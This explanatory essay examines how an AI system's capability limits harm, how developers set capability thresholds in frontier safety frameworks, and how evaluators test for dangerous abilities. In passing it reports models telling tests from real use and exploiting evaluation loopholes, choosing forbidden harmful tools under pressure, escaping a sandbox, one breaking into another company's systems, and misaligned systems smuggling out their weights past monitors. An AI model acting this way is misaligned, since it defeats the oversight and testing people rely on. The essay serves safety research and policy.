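# How an AI system's capability limits the harm it can do

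## What it means for capability to limit harm

An AI system's capability is what it can do when people help it perform at its best, even if it usually does less. Capability limits harm because a system cannot cause, or help someone cause, a harm that is beyond its abilities. AI developers, the evaluators who test their models and a growing number of regulators rely on this fact when they decide how much testing, protection and oversight a system needs. A weak system needs little, while one that could help a novice make a biological weapon needs a great deal. Much of the work is determining which kind a system is before its release.

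A moped's top speed limits the harm its rider can do. If the engine can't push it past 45 kilometres an hour on a level road, nobody can use it to cause a crash there at 120, and we can know this without knowing anything about the rider's character. But a moped at 45 can still kill a pedestrian, and many teenagers know how to remove the engine's speed restriction.

An AI example is the chess program in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which ties the company's precautions to what its models can do. A system that plays only chess poses no risk of catastrophe, by which Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It therefore needs no special protection, regardless of who owns it or what they want. The policy's example at the next level up is a system that gives information about biological weapons that a search engine would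 not turn up, but too unreliably to be of practical use. This system already has part of the ability, and only its errors prevent it from being useful. That limit is less secure, because developers are always working on reliability.

### What a serious harm needs

Ability alone is not enough to cause serious harm. The harm also requires access and either someone's intent or an error.

Access here means the tools, accounts, data, money and machines that a system has the permission and the equipment to act on. (Who may use the model is a separate matter, called "user access".) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares a system that has access to cloud computing with a customer service chatbot. Even if both run on the same model, the system with cloud access could do things the chatbot can't. For instance, it could set up new computing resources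 or copy out its own weights, the learned numbers that make a model what it is.

The harm a system can do also depends on the skills its users have or can hire. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) points out that a user can sometimes supply a skill the model lacks, or hire other people or AI systems to supply it. So a gap in the model's abilities rules out a harm only if nobody else involved can fill it. A model that could help a novice only halfway through a task might give a trained virologist all the help they need. The paper also notes, however, that very large-scale harm is hard to cause, and that even determined, well-resourced terrorist groups often fail. A system that helps with one obstacle may leave the others in place.

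Researchers use the word propensity, rather than intent, for what an AI system tends to do with its abilities. Propensity and capability can vary independently. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured propensity separately by giving models tools that simulated dangerous abilities, so that lack of skill would not affect the results. In each of 5,874 test tasks, the model could do its job with either a safe tool or a harmful one, and it was explicitly warned against the harmful one. The safe tool then kept returning errors while the researchers applied pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources.

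Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on the researchers' measure of how readily a model takes the harmful path. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name but left its function and warnings unchanged. Models' scores had little to do with their general capability. These were 2025 models in artificial settings, and the percentages are weak evidence about newer ones. But a tendency that can nearly quadruple when a tool is renamed is a poor basis for a guarantee.

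### Three routes to harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sorts harms by who, if anyone, is the adversary, because defences against a malicious person differ from defences against a malicious machine. Three of its groups are relevant here.

In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. The system's capability limits how much more harm that person can do with it than without it.

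An AI system can itself cause harm by knowingly acting against its developer's intentions, which researchers usually call misalignment. Its capability limits what it can carry out without human help, including getting past the people and programs that monitor it.

In an accident, nobody intends harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and causes a power cut by overloading a transmission line it did not know needed maintenance. A system needs some capability before anyone will put it in charge of a grid, where it could cause such an accident, but beyond that point more capability usually means fewer errors.

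The basic claim is weakest for this last route. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies for mistakes, and Shevlane and colleagues left incompetence out of their scheme because ordinary tests of accuracy and robustness already deal with it. An incompetent grid operator is dangerous because it is incompetent, and the damage it can do is limited by its access, meaning how much of the grid it controls.

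Real cases can combine the routes. In another of the DeepMind examples, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights. Harms can also arise from many people, firms and systems acting on one another, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues call these structural risks and set them aside because a developer can do much less about them. Testing a single model also reveals little about them.

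### Models, agents and teams of agents

"AI system" can mean a model, an agent or a team of agents, and a limit that holds for one may not hold for another. A model is a program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. An agent is a model that has tools and plans and acts over many steps with little human intervention. It can search, run code, read the result and try again. A team is several agents that divide up a job, check one another or compete.

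The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a large group of mostly Chinese companies and institutes with some foreign experts, describes capability gains as coming increasingly from models, tools and environments in combination. Its boundary for "frontier AI" therefore moves with tools and permissions as well as with models. For example, a model that is bad at long multiplication becomes good at it once somebody connects a calculator. A test showing that the bare model cannot do something therefore does not carry over to an agent built on it next month.

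A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters, run them and modify them. Safeguards are measures that lower risk at a given level of capability. The developer of a closed model can filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, secure the weights and release the model only to a restricted group. The developer of an open-weight model loses control of most of these safeguards. Anyone can attach tools to the model, train it further or remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The main limit on the harm it can do is then its own capability, including whatever a determined owner can add.

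### Why decisions came to rest on capability

A developer must decide whether to release a system before anyone knows who will use it or what they will want, and before it has done any damage. With most products, a company can watch for injuries and correct the design. Shah and colleagues argue that severe harms are too damaging for society to observe first and respond to afterwards. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

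Capability is the ingredient of harm that a developer can test in-house. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares it with two other possible bases for a safety threshold, training computation and estimated risk. (The Forum is an industry body for the large AI developers, so its members had an interest in a measure they could accept, but the reasoning holds up regardless.) The amount of computation used in training is easy to measure but only loosely connected with danger, since better algorithms let smaller models do what once took large ones. Aviation regulators use risk directly when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have decades of data on how aircraft fail, and AI developers have nothing comparable. Capability is more closely tied to harm than computation is, and easier to measure than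 risk. The Forum acknowledges that a threshold based on capability alone may miss how people will actually use the system.

To turn a concern into a usable threshold, developers begin with a threat model, which describes a path from an AI system to a specific serious harm, including the actor, the steps and the obstacles. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes Google DeepMind's procedure, which is to identify the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then work out the minimum set of abilities a model would need for each. That minimum becomes a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Below the threshold, the developer can argue that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause harm by that path. Shah and colleagues call this an "inability" case,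 and it requires no extra safeguards.

The procedure deliberately assumes the worst about intent. Shevlane and colleagues proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if it has the abilities to cause extreme harm when misused or misaligned. Most users do not intend such harm, so the rule will put heavy protection around some models that would never have hurt anyone. However, developers can apply it without predicting the motives of millions of strangers.

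This approach depends on testing, however, which has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. People chose to rely on capability because it was the part they could measure, and the case for doing so weakens if measurement gets worse.

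### From one company's policy to law

The idea of tying precautions to measured ability came from ARC Evals, now called METR, in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy from a major AI company on 19 September that year. It modelled the policy on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs, in which each level has stricter rules than the last, and committed to pause the training of stronger models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Its announcement compared this approach to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling their products. Anthropic revised the policy in 2026. Published policies in which a developer links capability thresholds to tests and safeguards are now called frontier safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, including Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute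 from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They also promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds. Of the other eight signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the twelve, notes that lawmakers had begun to build on the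 voluntary texts. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds. Signatories to the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what models can do, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached.

To meet that last condition, a company has to find out how high the model's ability is, how sure it can be of the answer, and how fast the ability is changing. The third question doesn't arise with mopeds. In a text for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Anthropic asked readers to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of gaining a dangerous power nobody had designed, such as a rocket boost. A regulator of such cars would want to test every new model and to know before the test how much room was left below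 the threshold, because the safeguards for the next tier take time to build.

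## Setting capability thresholds

Developers must set a capability threshold before anyone can know how far below it a model is. They work backwards from a harm they are unwilling to risk, and their choices along the way determine which models count as dangerous.

### From an intolerable outcome to a testable level

A developer starts with an outcome it will not tolerate. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that outcome is a harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets thresholds for an area of ability only if the ability could plausibly lead to such harm and tests can measure it. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

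That last condition excludes harms that build up slowly while society can still respond, so the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework dropped the thresholds for persuasion that the first version had. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns the risk to other policies, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unpersuasive and thought that OpenAI still had to deal with the risk, even if much of the response must come from society. The old top threshold, which Mowshowitz quotes, described content that could move almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such an ability could do severe harm, but the harm would probably come gradually, through elections and public opinion, and with many contributors, so it fails OpenAI's conditions. Google DeepMind's framework does have a category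 for harmful manipulation, according to METR.

Fixed categories also miss risks that nobody anticipated. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's 2025 assessment of twelve companies' policies, scored most of them close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

After defining the outcome, the developer lists the paths to it. Meta's framework, which METR quotes, has three paths for biological weapons: small groups of low or moderate skill using known weapons, skilled and well-resourced groups producing more harmful ones, and groups with extensive resources developing something new. On the first path, for example, a few people with undergraduate science degrees might want to make and release a known agent.

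They currently face several obstacles. They may not be able to tell good information from bad, and they lack laboratory skill, including the ability to work out why something failed. They also need materials, equipment, a way to release the agent, and enough luck to avoid getting caught. A model that answers questions can help a lot with the first two obstacles but much less with the rest.

OpenAI studies nuclear risks but has not set a separate capability threshold for them. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet European and Californian rules, points out that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, and that much of the necessary knowledge is classified. A model could explain a lot of physics without removing those obstacles.

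For the small biological group, a model becomes dangerous when it is roughly as able as an expert adviser. Its advice has to be right, because these people cannot check it, and it has to fit their situation and get them past failures. OpenAI sets a threshold at about this point. A model crosses it when its guidance resembles a conversation with a specialist and lets a novice troubleshoot successfully. A model below the threshold may already give step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. The main difference is whether the novice succeeds, which nobody can judge just by reading the model's answers.

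So the level has to refer to people's performance. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they would have had. A testable version of this threshold might be that, on harmless tasks that need the same skills, novices with the model complete the hard stages significantly more often than novices without it, though someone still has to define "significantly".

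The level also has to be far enough below the danger point to leave time for a response. Anthropic's first policy required a buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model with six times the effective training computation could reach the threshold. A year later Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to provide this buffer, and that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques. It dropped the sixfold figure and now relies on judgement about how far away a threshold is.

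A warning that a model may have reached a capability threshold can come before the developer's safeguards are ready, as it did at OpenAI. The company's framework has two levels, High and Critical, and it promises to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified any. Sixteen months after publishing the framework, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. The threshold led OpenAI to pause work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, but the company was still strengthening its protections at the time.

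### How three developers word their thresholds

The wording below comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, and the second version of OpenAI's framework. Google DeepMind's wording comes from version 3.0 of its framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

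| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with what | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team that includes recent PhDs from top programmes | Having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, with no AI better than that of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
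| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model and its equipment can do all the work | Not stated | For the expert, a new threat on a par with the agents US health authorities rank as most dangerous; for the model alone, any regulated or new biological threat |
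| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 (from METR) | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

The capabilities a model needs to reach a threshold depend on whom it would be helping. A novice making a known weapon needs help with nearly everything, but the knowledge exists and the model only has to convey it reliably. An expert team making a new weapon needs much less help, but the model has to supply knowledge that very few people have. A model could cross either threshold without crossing the other, so a framework needs a threshold for each case.

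The baseline is important, even though it appears in the small print. If a developer compares each new model with whatever is already on the market, every release will look like a small step, even though ten such releases can add up to a lot of help for a novice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this by comparing with a world that has no modern chatbots. Anthropic does something similar for novel weapons, with 2023 as its reference year. Its known-weapons threshold requires that the model "significantly help" the actor, but doesn't specify what the help is measured against.

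OpenAI's definitions of severe harm have surprisingly little effect on how it words its capability thresholds. Its governance document counts any incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe, while the Preparedness Framework sets the minimum at thousands of deaths or injuries. Yet the middle biological tier in the first document and the High threshold in the second are almost word for word the same. If OpenAI had derived the thresholds strictly from the harm, the much lower minimum should have changed the wording. Perhaps the same expert-level help would enable an attack of either size, but neither document argues this.

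Frameworks differ even more on hacking. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Google DeepMind also has a cyber category. The threshold table in Anthropic's current policy has no row for hacking, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats that the 2025 version covered.

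### Vague words and the case for them

Words like "significantly", "meaningful" and "many" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records one such decision. In expert-led tests, Astra took over a hardened web browser and escaped its protective sandbox, then combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it. OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. That seems sensible, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and a company under more commercial pressure could have used the same wording to conclude that the model did not meet the threshold.

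SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most policies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The scores reflect whether a commitment exists on paper, regardless of its quality or whether the company keeps it, and they predate the 2026 revisions. A company that matched the best policy on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's immaturity cannot fully explain the low scores.

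Developers have reasons for wording thresholds loosely. Anthropic argues that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks, or can flag a model long before it is dangerous. Its best tests also change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. In a passage of its framework that METR quotes, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds on the grounds that the understanding of AI risk is still developing. Anthropic concedes that loose wording has a drawback, because one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

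These are good reasons to leave the choice of test open, but weaker reasons to leave the threshold itself open, because a company can name the actor, the baseline and the severity years ahead without committing to a particular test. Anthropic did this for its novel-weapons threshold, whose footnotes give the team's budget, its members' training, the number of specialists they would otherwise have to choose from and the year of the AI they would otherwise use. Anthropic could have defined the known-weapons threshold in the row above in the same way.

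### When thresholds move

Critics also suspect that companies move thresholds as their models get close. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set a novel-weapons threshold at a model that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic replaced this in May with the current wording, which lowers the required damage to a level comparable with COVID-19 but requires the model to stand in for a world-leading specialist through the whole job. A model that gave expert teams a lot of help without replacing the specialist could have crossed the February threshold but would not cross the current one.

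The policy's change log gives only one reason for the new wording, that it better tracks "the threat model of concern". That may well be true, since the new text is clearer about who the actor is and what stops them, as a threshold derived from a threat model should be. Anthropic gave a fuller explanation in October 2024, when it downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. It said it had adopted this threshold while it developed a better sense of the threats, and had since decided that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026.

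*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and noted that outsiders cannot tell honest corrections from retreats unless companies log and explain their changes. A log helps, but even Anthropic's detailed one doesn't settle the question for novel weapons. A stronger check would be for the company to judge its newest model under both the old and new wording and publish both results, since matching results would show that the edit was harmless.

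OpenAI's cyber threshold is a counterexample. The company wrote the Critical wording in April 2025 and applied it unchanged to Astra in September 2026, even though this set back its release schedule somewhat. However, OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new text will apply to models at least as capable as Astra, so any loosening would matter more than it would have in 2025.

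### Outcomes, estimated risk or capability

A threshold can describe outcomes instead of abilities, as Meta's does. The company lists catastrophes and the scenarios that could produce them, then asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. The Frontier Model Forum sees an advantage in this approach because many abilities have both good and bad uses, while the scenarios a developer wants to prevent stay much the same from one model to the next. But the word "uniquely" creates a loophole. If a rival's model already enables a scenario, a second model that enables it does not meet the threshold, even though it gives attackers another source of help.

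The most direct approach is to set a threshold on risk itself, as aviation does with its tolerated probability of catastrophic failure. This makes the value judgement about acceptable risk explicit. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that a company with no stated tolerance still has one implicit in its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot examine it or notice if it becomes laxer. However, it is hard to turn a probability into something a developer can test.

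An example with invented numbers shows how large the difficulty is. Suppose that a society will accept an extra chance of 1 in 1,000 per year that somebody uses a model to cause a biological catastrophe. Suppose also that one group a year makes a serious attempt, and that every such group uses the model. Now divide the job into the stages that depend on knowledge, where the model helps, and everything else. Without the model, a group gets through the knowledge stages 5% of the time. Groups that manage it then get through everything else 1% of the time, with or without the model. For small probabilities, the risk that the model adds is approximately:

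added yearly probability = attempts per year × chance of passing everything else × (chance of passing the knowledge stages with the model − chance without it)

The model uses up the whole allowance when the difference in brackets reaches 10 percentage points, because 1 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. A model therefore reaches the capability threshold when it raises novices' success at the knowledge stages from 5% to 15%. A developer could test for this with a trial of about 140 people in each group, which would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

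However, the number of attempts and the chance of succeeding at everything else were guesses. If both are three times higher than guessed, the model is allowed to add only 1.1 percentage points, and the threshold falls from 15% to about 6%. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 6,000 people in each group. If both are three times lower, the threshold rises to 95%, and a developer could release a model that makes nearly every novice competent. Errors of this size would be unsurprising because serious attempts at biological attack are rare.

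The example also assumes that the model is the only one in the world. If ten developers each accept a risk of 1 in 1,000, the total risk to society is close to 1 in 100.

This is why most companies state thresholds as capabilities, which the Frontier Model Forum calls an effective compromise. They can test an ability without knowing how many terrorists there are. But a developer still relies on guesses when it decides what counts as "significant" help, because it implicitly chooses a number like the 15% above and everything that number depends on. Google DeepMind's wording shows this dependence, since nobody can estimate "additional expected harm" without some view of how many people will try and how often they will fail for other reasons. Calculations like the one above are too fragile to set a threshold, but a developer that published its own would at least show which guesses its threshold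 depends on.

### What European and Californian rules require

The EU's Code of Practice is more specific than California's law about what a threshold must contain. For each serious risk it identifies, a company must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that has not yet been reached. It may add other measures, such as propensity or estimated risk. The text, which METR reproduces, lets the company choose the actor, the baseline and the severity.

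The requirement for an unreached tier guards against a framework that runs out just as models become dangerous, and OpenAI may already have hit it. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's governance document uses nearly the same words as the Critical threshold, which the company judged in September that Astra had met. On a plain reading of the Code, OpenAI now needs a fourth cyber tier, describing something worse than a model that can break into many well-defended critical systems by itself. The same document lists harmful manipulation among the serious risks but gives no tiers for it, and calls its approach exploratory. (It is a public summary, and the version that regulators see may contain more.)

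California's Senate Bill 53 requires less, since developers must explain their thresholds but need not set several tiers. A company that fails to follow what it wrote can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A prosecutor can check compliance with an exact threshold much more easily than with a phrase like "meaningful uplift". The law therefore rewards the vagueness that SaferAI criticised, unless regulators or courts start to require more precise terms.

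## Testing for dangerous capabilities

After a developer sets a threshold, evaluators check whether a new model crosses it. They use dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. The cheapest is a quiz that a computer marks, and the most expensive is a trial with more than a hundred people that lasts for months. Nobody can run the expensive kind on every model, so evaluators have to decide how much testing each one needs.

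### Deciding how much to test

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers whose models are well behind the best. It starts with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, because they cost little to run. A model needs no further testing if it meets three conditions. It must score below the leading models of early 2024 on general benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and programming. It must score well below both those models and human experts on a few benchmarks related to weapons, hacking and AI research. Its developer must also not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data, since a model trained on gene sequences might fail a mathematics test and still be dangerous in biology.

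The template leaves the cut-off scores blank, but developers could use its reference scores to set them. On BioLP-Bench, a benchmark about laboratory protocols, experts averaged 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and its older GPT-4o scored 20%. A cautious developer might therefore move to full testing when a model scores about 15%.

The comparison is with a fixed year, as in OpenAI's thresholds, because a model can be behind the frontier and still be dangerous. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on a set of hacking tasks run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A quick test should compare the model with one that somebody has already shown to be safe, however old it is.

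METR's template requires full testing once a model fails any of the conditions. The developer must repeat the tests for any later model trained with at least four times as much effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms). It must also repeat them at least every six months, because developers keep finding ways to get better performance from models they have already trained.

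Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the large developers test in stages. They first compare the new model with one they have already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks, they can stop, though if the old model was safe only because of its safeguards, the new one needs them too. Otherwise they look for a bottleneck, an ability that experts think an actor lacks and would need to cause the harm, such as laboratory skill for novices. If the model cannot supply that ability, the obstacle remains even if everyone has the model. If the developers can find no such obstacle, they have people work through a simulation of a large part of the path to harm, with and without the model.

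A developer can also assume that a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold without establishing whether it has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says it is hard to say with full confidence whether the model has reached the threshold for known weapons. The company treats the model as if it had and applies the matching protections, so further tests at that threshold would change little. Testing is worthwhile when the result could allow a developer to do without a safeguard or require it to add one. This is why Anthropic sometimes omits uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

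### Question sets, agent tasks and expert probing

A question set measures what a model knows. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions about virology, many of which depend on images. An evaluator can run a question set on every version of a model during training and compare the scores directly. However, a question set cannot show whether a person could use the answers, and it stops being informative once the best models all score near the top.

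In an automated task, the model gets tools and a long job, and a computer grades the result. These tasks come closer to testing what an attacker would need, since the model must plan, notice its errors and keep going. Experts must spend a lot of time designing the job and the grading, but repeating the test takes only computing time.

Grading is often the weak point of these tests. One of Anthropic's tasks asks a model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus but get past gene synthesis companies' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten viruses. But the grader can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus. A score could therefore be too low or too high, and Anthropic plans to drop the test.

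In red teaming, specialists try to get the model to help with a catastrophic scenario and then rate the help. Anthropic's scale for this help, called uplift, runs from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. With so few raters and such wide disagreement, it remains largely unclear how much the model helps in chemistry.

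Experts notice problems that an automatic grader would miss. Anthropic's reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten, and yields and doses that were guesses. They also found that the model reassured users about practical obstacles until challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors, while others carried them into later steps. An expert's success with a model is therefore poor evidence that a novice would succeed with it.

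Automated tasks and expert probing can both underestimate a model's capabilities if the model refuses to help. Anthropic therefore ran many of its biology tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the training that makes it refuse. Even that version occasionally declined, but Anthropic judged that this did not affect its conclusions.

### Uplift trials

A controlled uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people do a task. The evaluator gives two groups the same task, lets only one group use the model, and compares the results. If the evaluator assigns people to the groups at random, any other differences between the groups should be due to chance.

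RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of this kind, which AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill worked on security challenges, including finding and exploiting software flaws. Half had AI tools and half did not. The range of skill lets the researchers see who benefits from the tools. A model could be very useful to someone of intermediate skill but useless to a beginner who does not know what to ask or an expert who does not need it.

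The trial was large for this field, but its size still limited what it could detect. If 5% of people without AI could complete a hard task, a trial with about 78 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if AI raised that figure to roughly 20%. A smaller improvement could easily go unnoticed, even though it would matter if thousands of people had the model. The trial also took about five months, while new leading models were appearing every few weeks or months.

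Trials in biology have often been much smaller. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Institute looked at seven companies and listed no such trial for the other six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

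If such a trial were scored only as pass or fail, ten people in each group would reliably reveal only a very large effect, such as a rise from 5% to about 70%. Grading the plans on a scale helps because it counts partial improvements, but small trials can still give odd results. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, describes a later virology trial in which participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Claude Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 was probably not a worse assistant than its predecessor. It is more likely that a difference of one error between groups can arise by chance, and if so, the 2.3-error improvement with Mythos Preview is weaker evidence of a better assistant than it appears.

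Uplift trials also leave out much of what a real attempt would involve. Assessing a written plan does not show whether it would work in a laboratory, and a paid participant with two days may give up on a problem that a determined group with a year would keep working on.

### The expert-team exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is harder to test than its threshold for known ones, because the model must be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist, and evaluators cannot recruit a control group of such specialists. Anthropic instead gives scientists the model and a difficult but harmless problem, then assesses how far the model makes up for the expertise they lack.

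In the exercise for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, five biologists with PhDs worked with experts in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. If the model could replace specialist knowledge, the generalists should have done about as well, and they nearly did. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

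The specialists were still better on technical details. For example, they noticed a trade-off that the model had not pointed out, involving several resistance genes that act on connected pathways. The result is some evidence that the model can replace ordinary specialists. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's threshold, because there were only five teams and plant pathologists are not usually among the handful of people the threshold describes.

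The exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, was larger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its results from Anthropic's system card. The exercise had two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Thirteen participants in the first scenario and 14 in the second thought they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. Their estimate for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. But no submission from this exercise or earlier ones scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

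The estimate of working days saved by the model nearly doubled, but the scores for feasibility, meaning whether the plan would work, remained low. A team that does three weeks' worth of planning in two days is not much closer to its goal if the plan is unworkable. Both numbers are also opinions, because the exercise had no control group. Every team had the model, so participants and graders had to imagine how the work would have gone without it.

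Anthropic's case that its models are below the novel-weapons threshold depends on the quality of the models' judgement. For Mythos 5.1, it cited weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch. A team using such a model would still need an expert to catch those mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that this model had not improved on several of those weaknesses. Mythos 5.2 was good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but it still relied on papers that were only superficially relevant and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas.

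Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic never said "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and each time the company decides afterwards that the improvement was not enough to cross the threshold. He doubts that this method would give warning of a sudden jump.

This is a good objection, and Anthropic's own tests show that the company could do better. Anthropic had said that a score of 0.80 on two long virology tasks would be notable for the known-weapons threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, which helped persuade the company that the model might have crossed that threshold. Under METR's template, developers would go further and publish two numbers for each threshold: a score below which they are confident that a model has not reached it, and their best estimate of the score that a model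 would get if it had reached it.

Anthropic could have announced before the test, for instance, that a feasibility score of 6 from a team without specialists would count as crossing the threshold. The number would be partly arbitrary, but announcing it in advance would prevent the company from adjusting it to suit the result and would let outsiders see how close a score of 3 was to the threshold.

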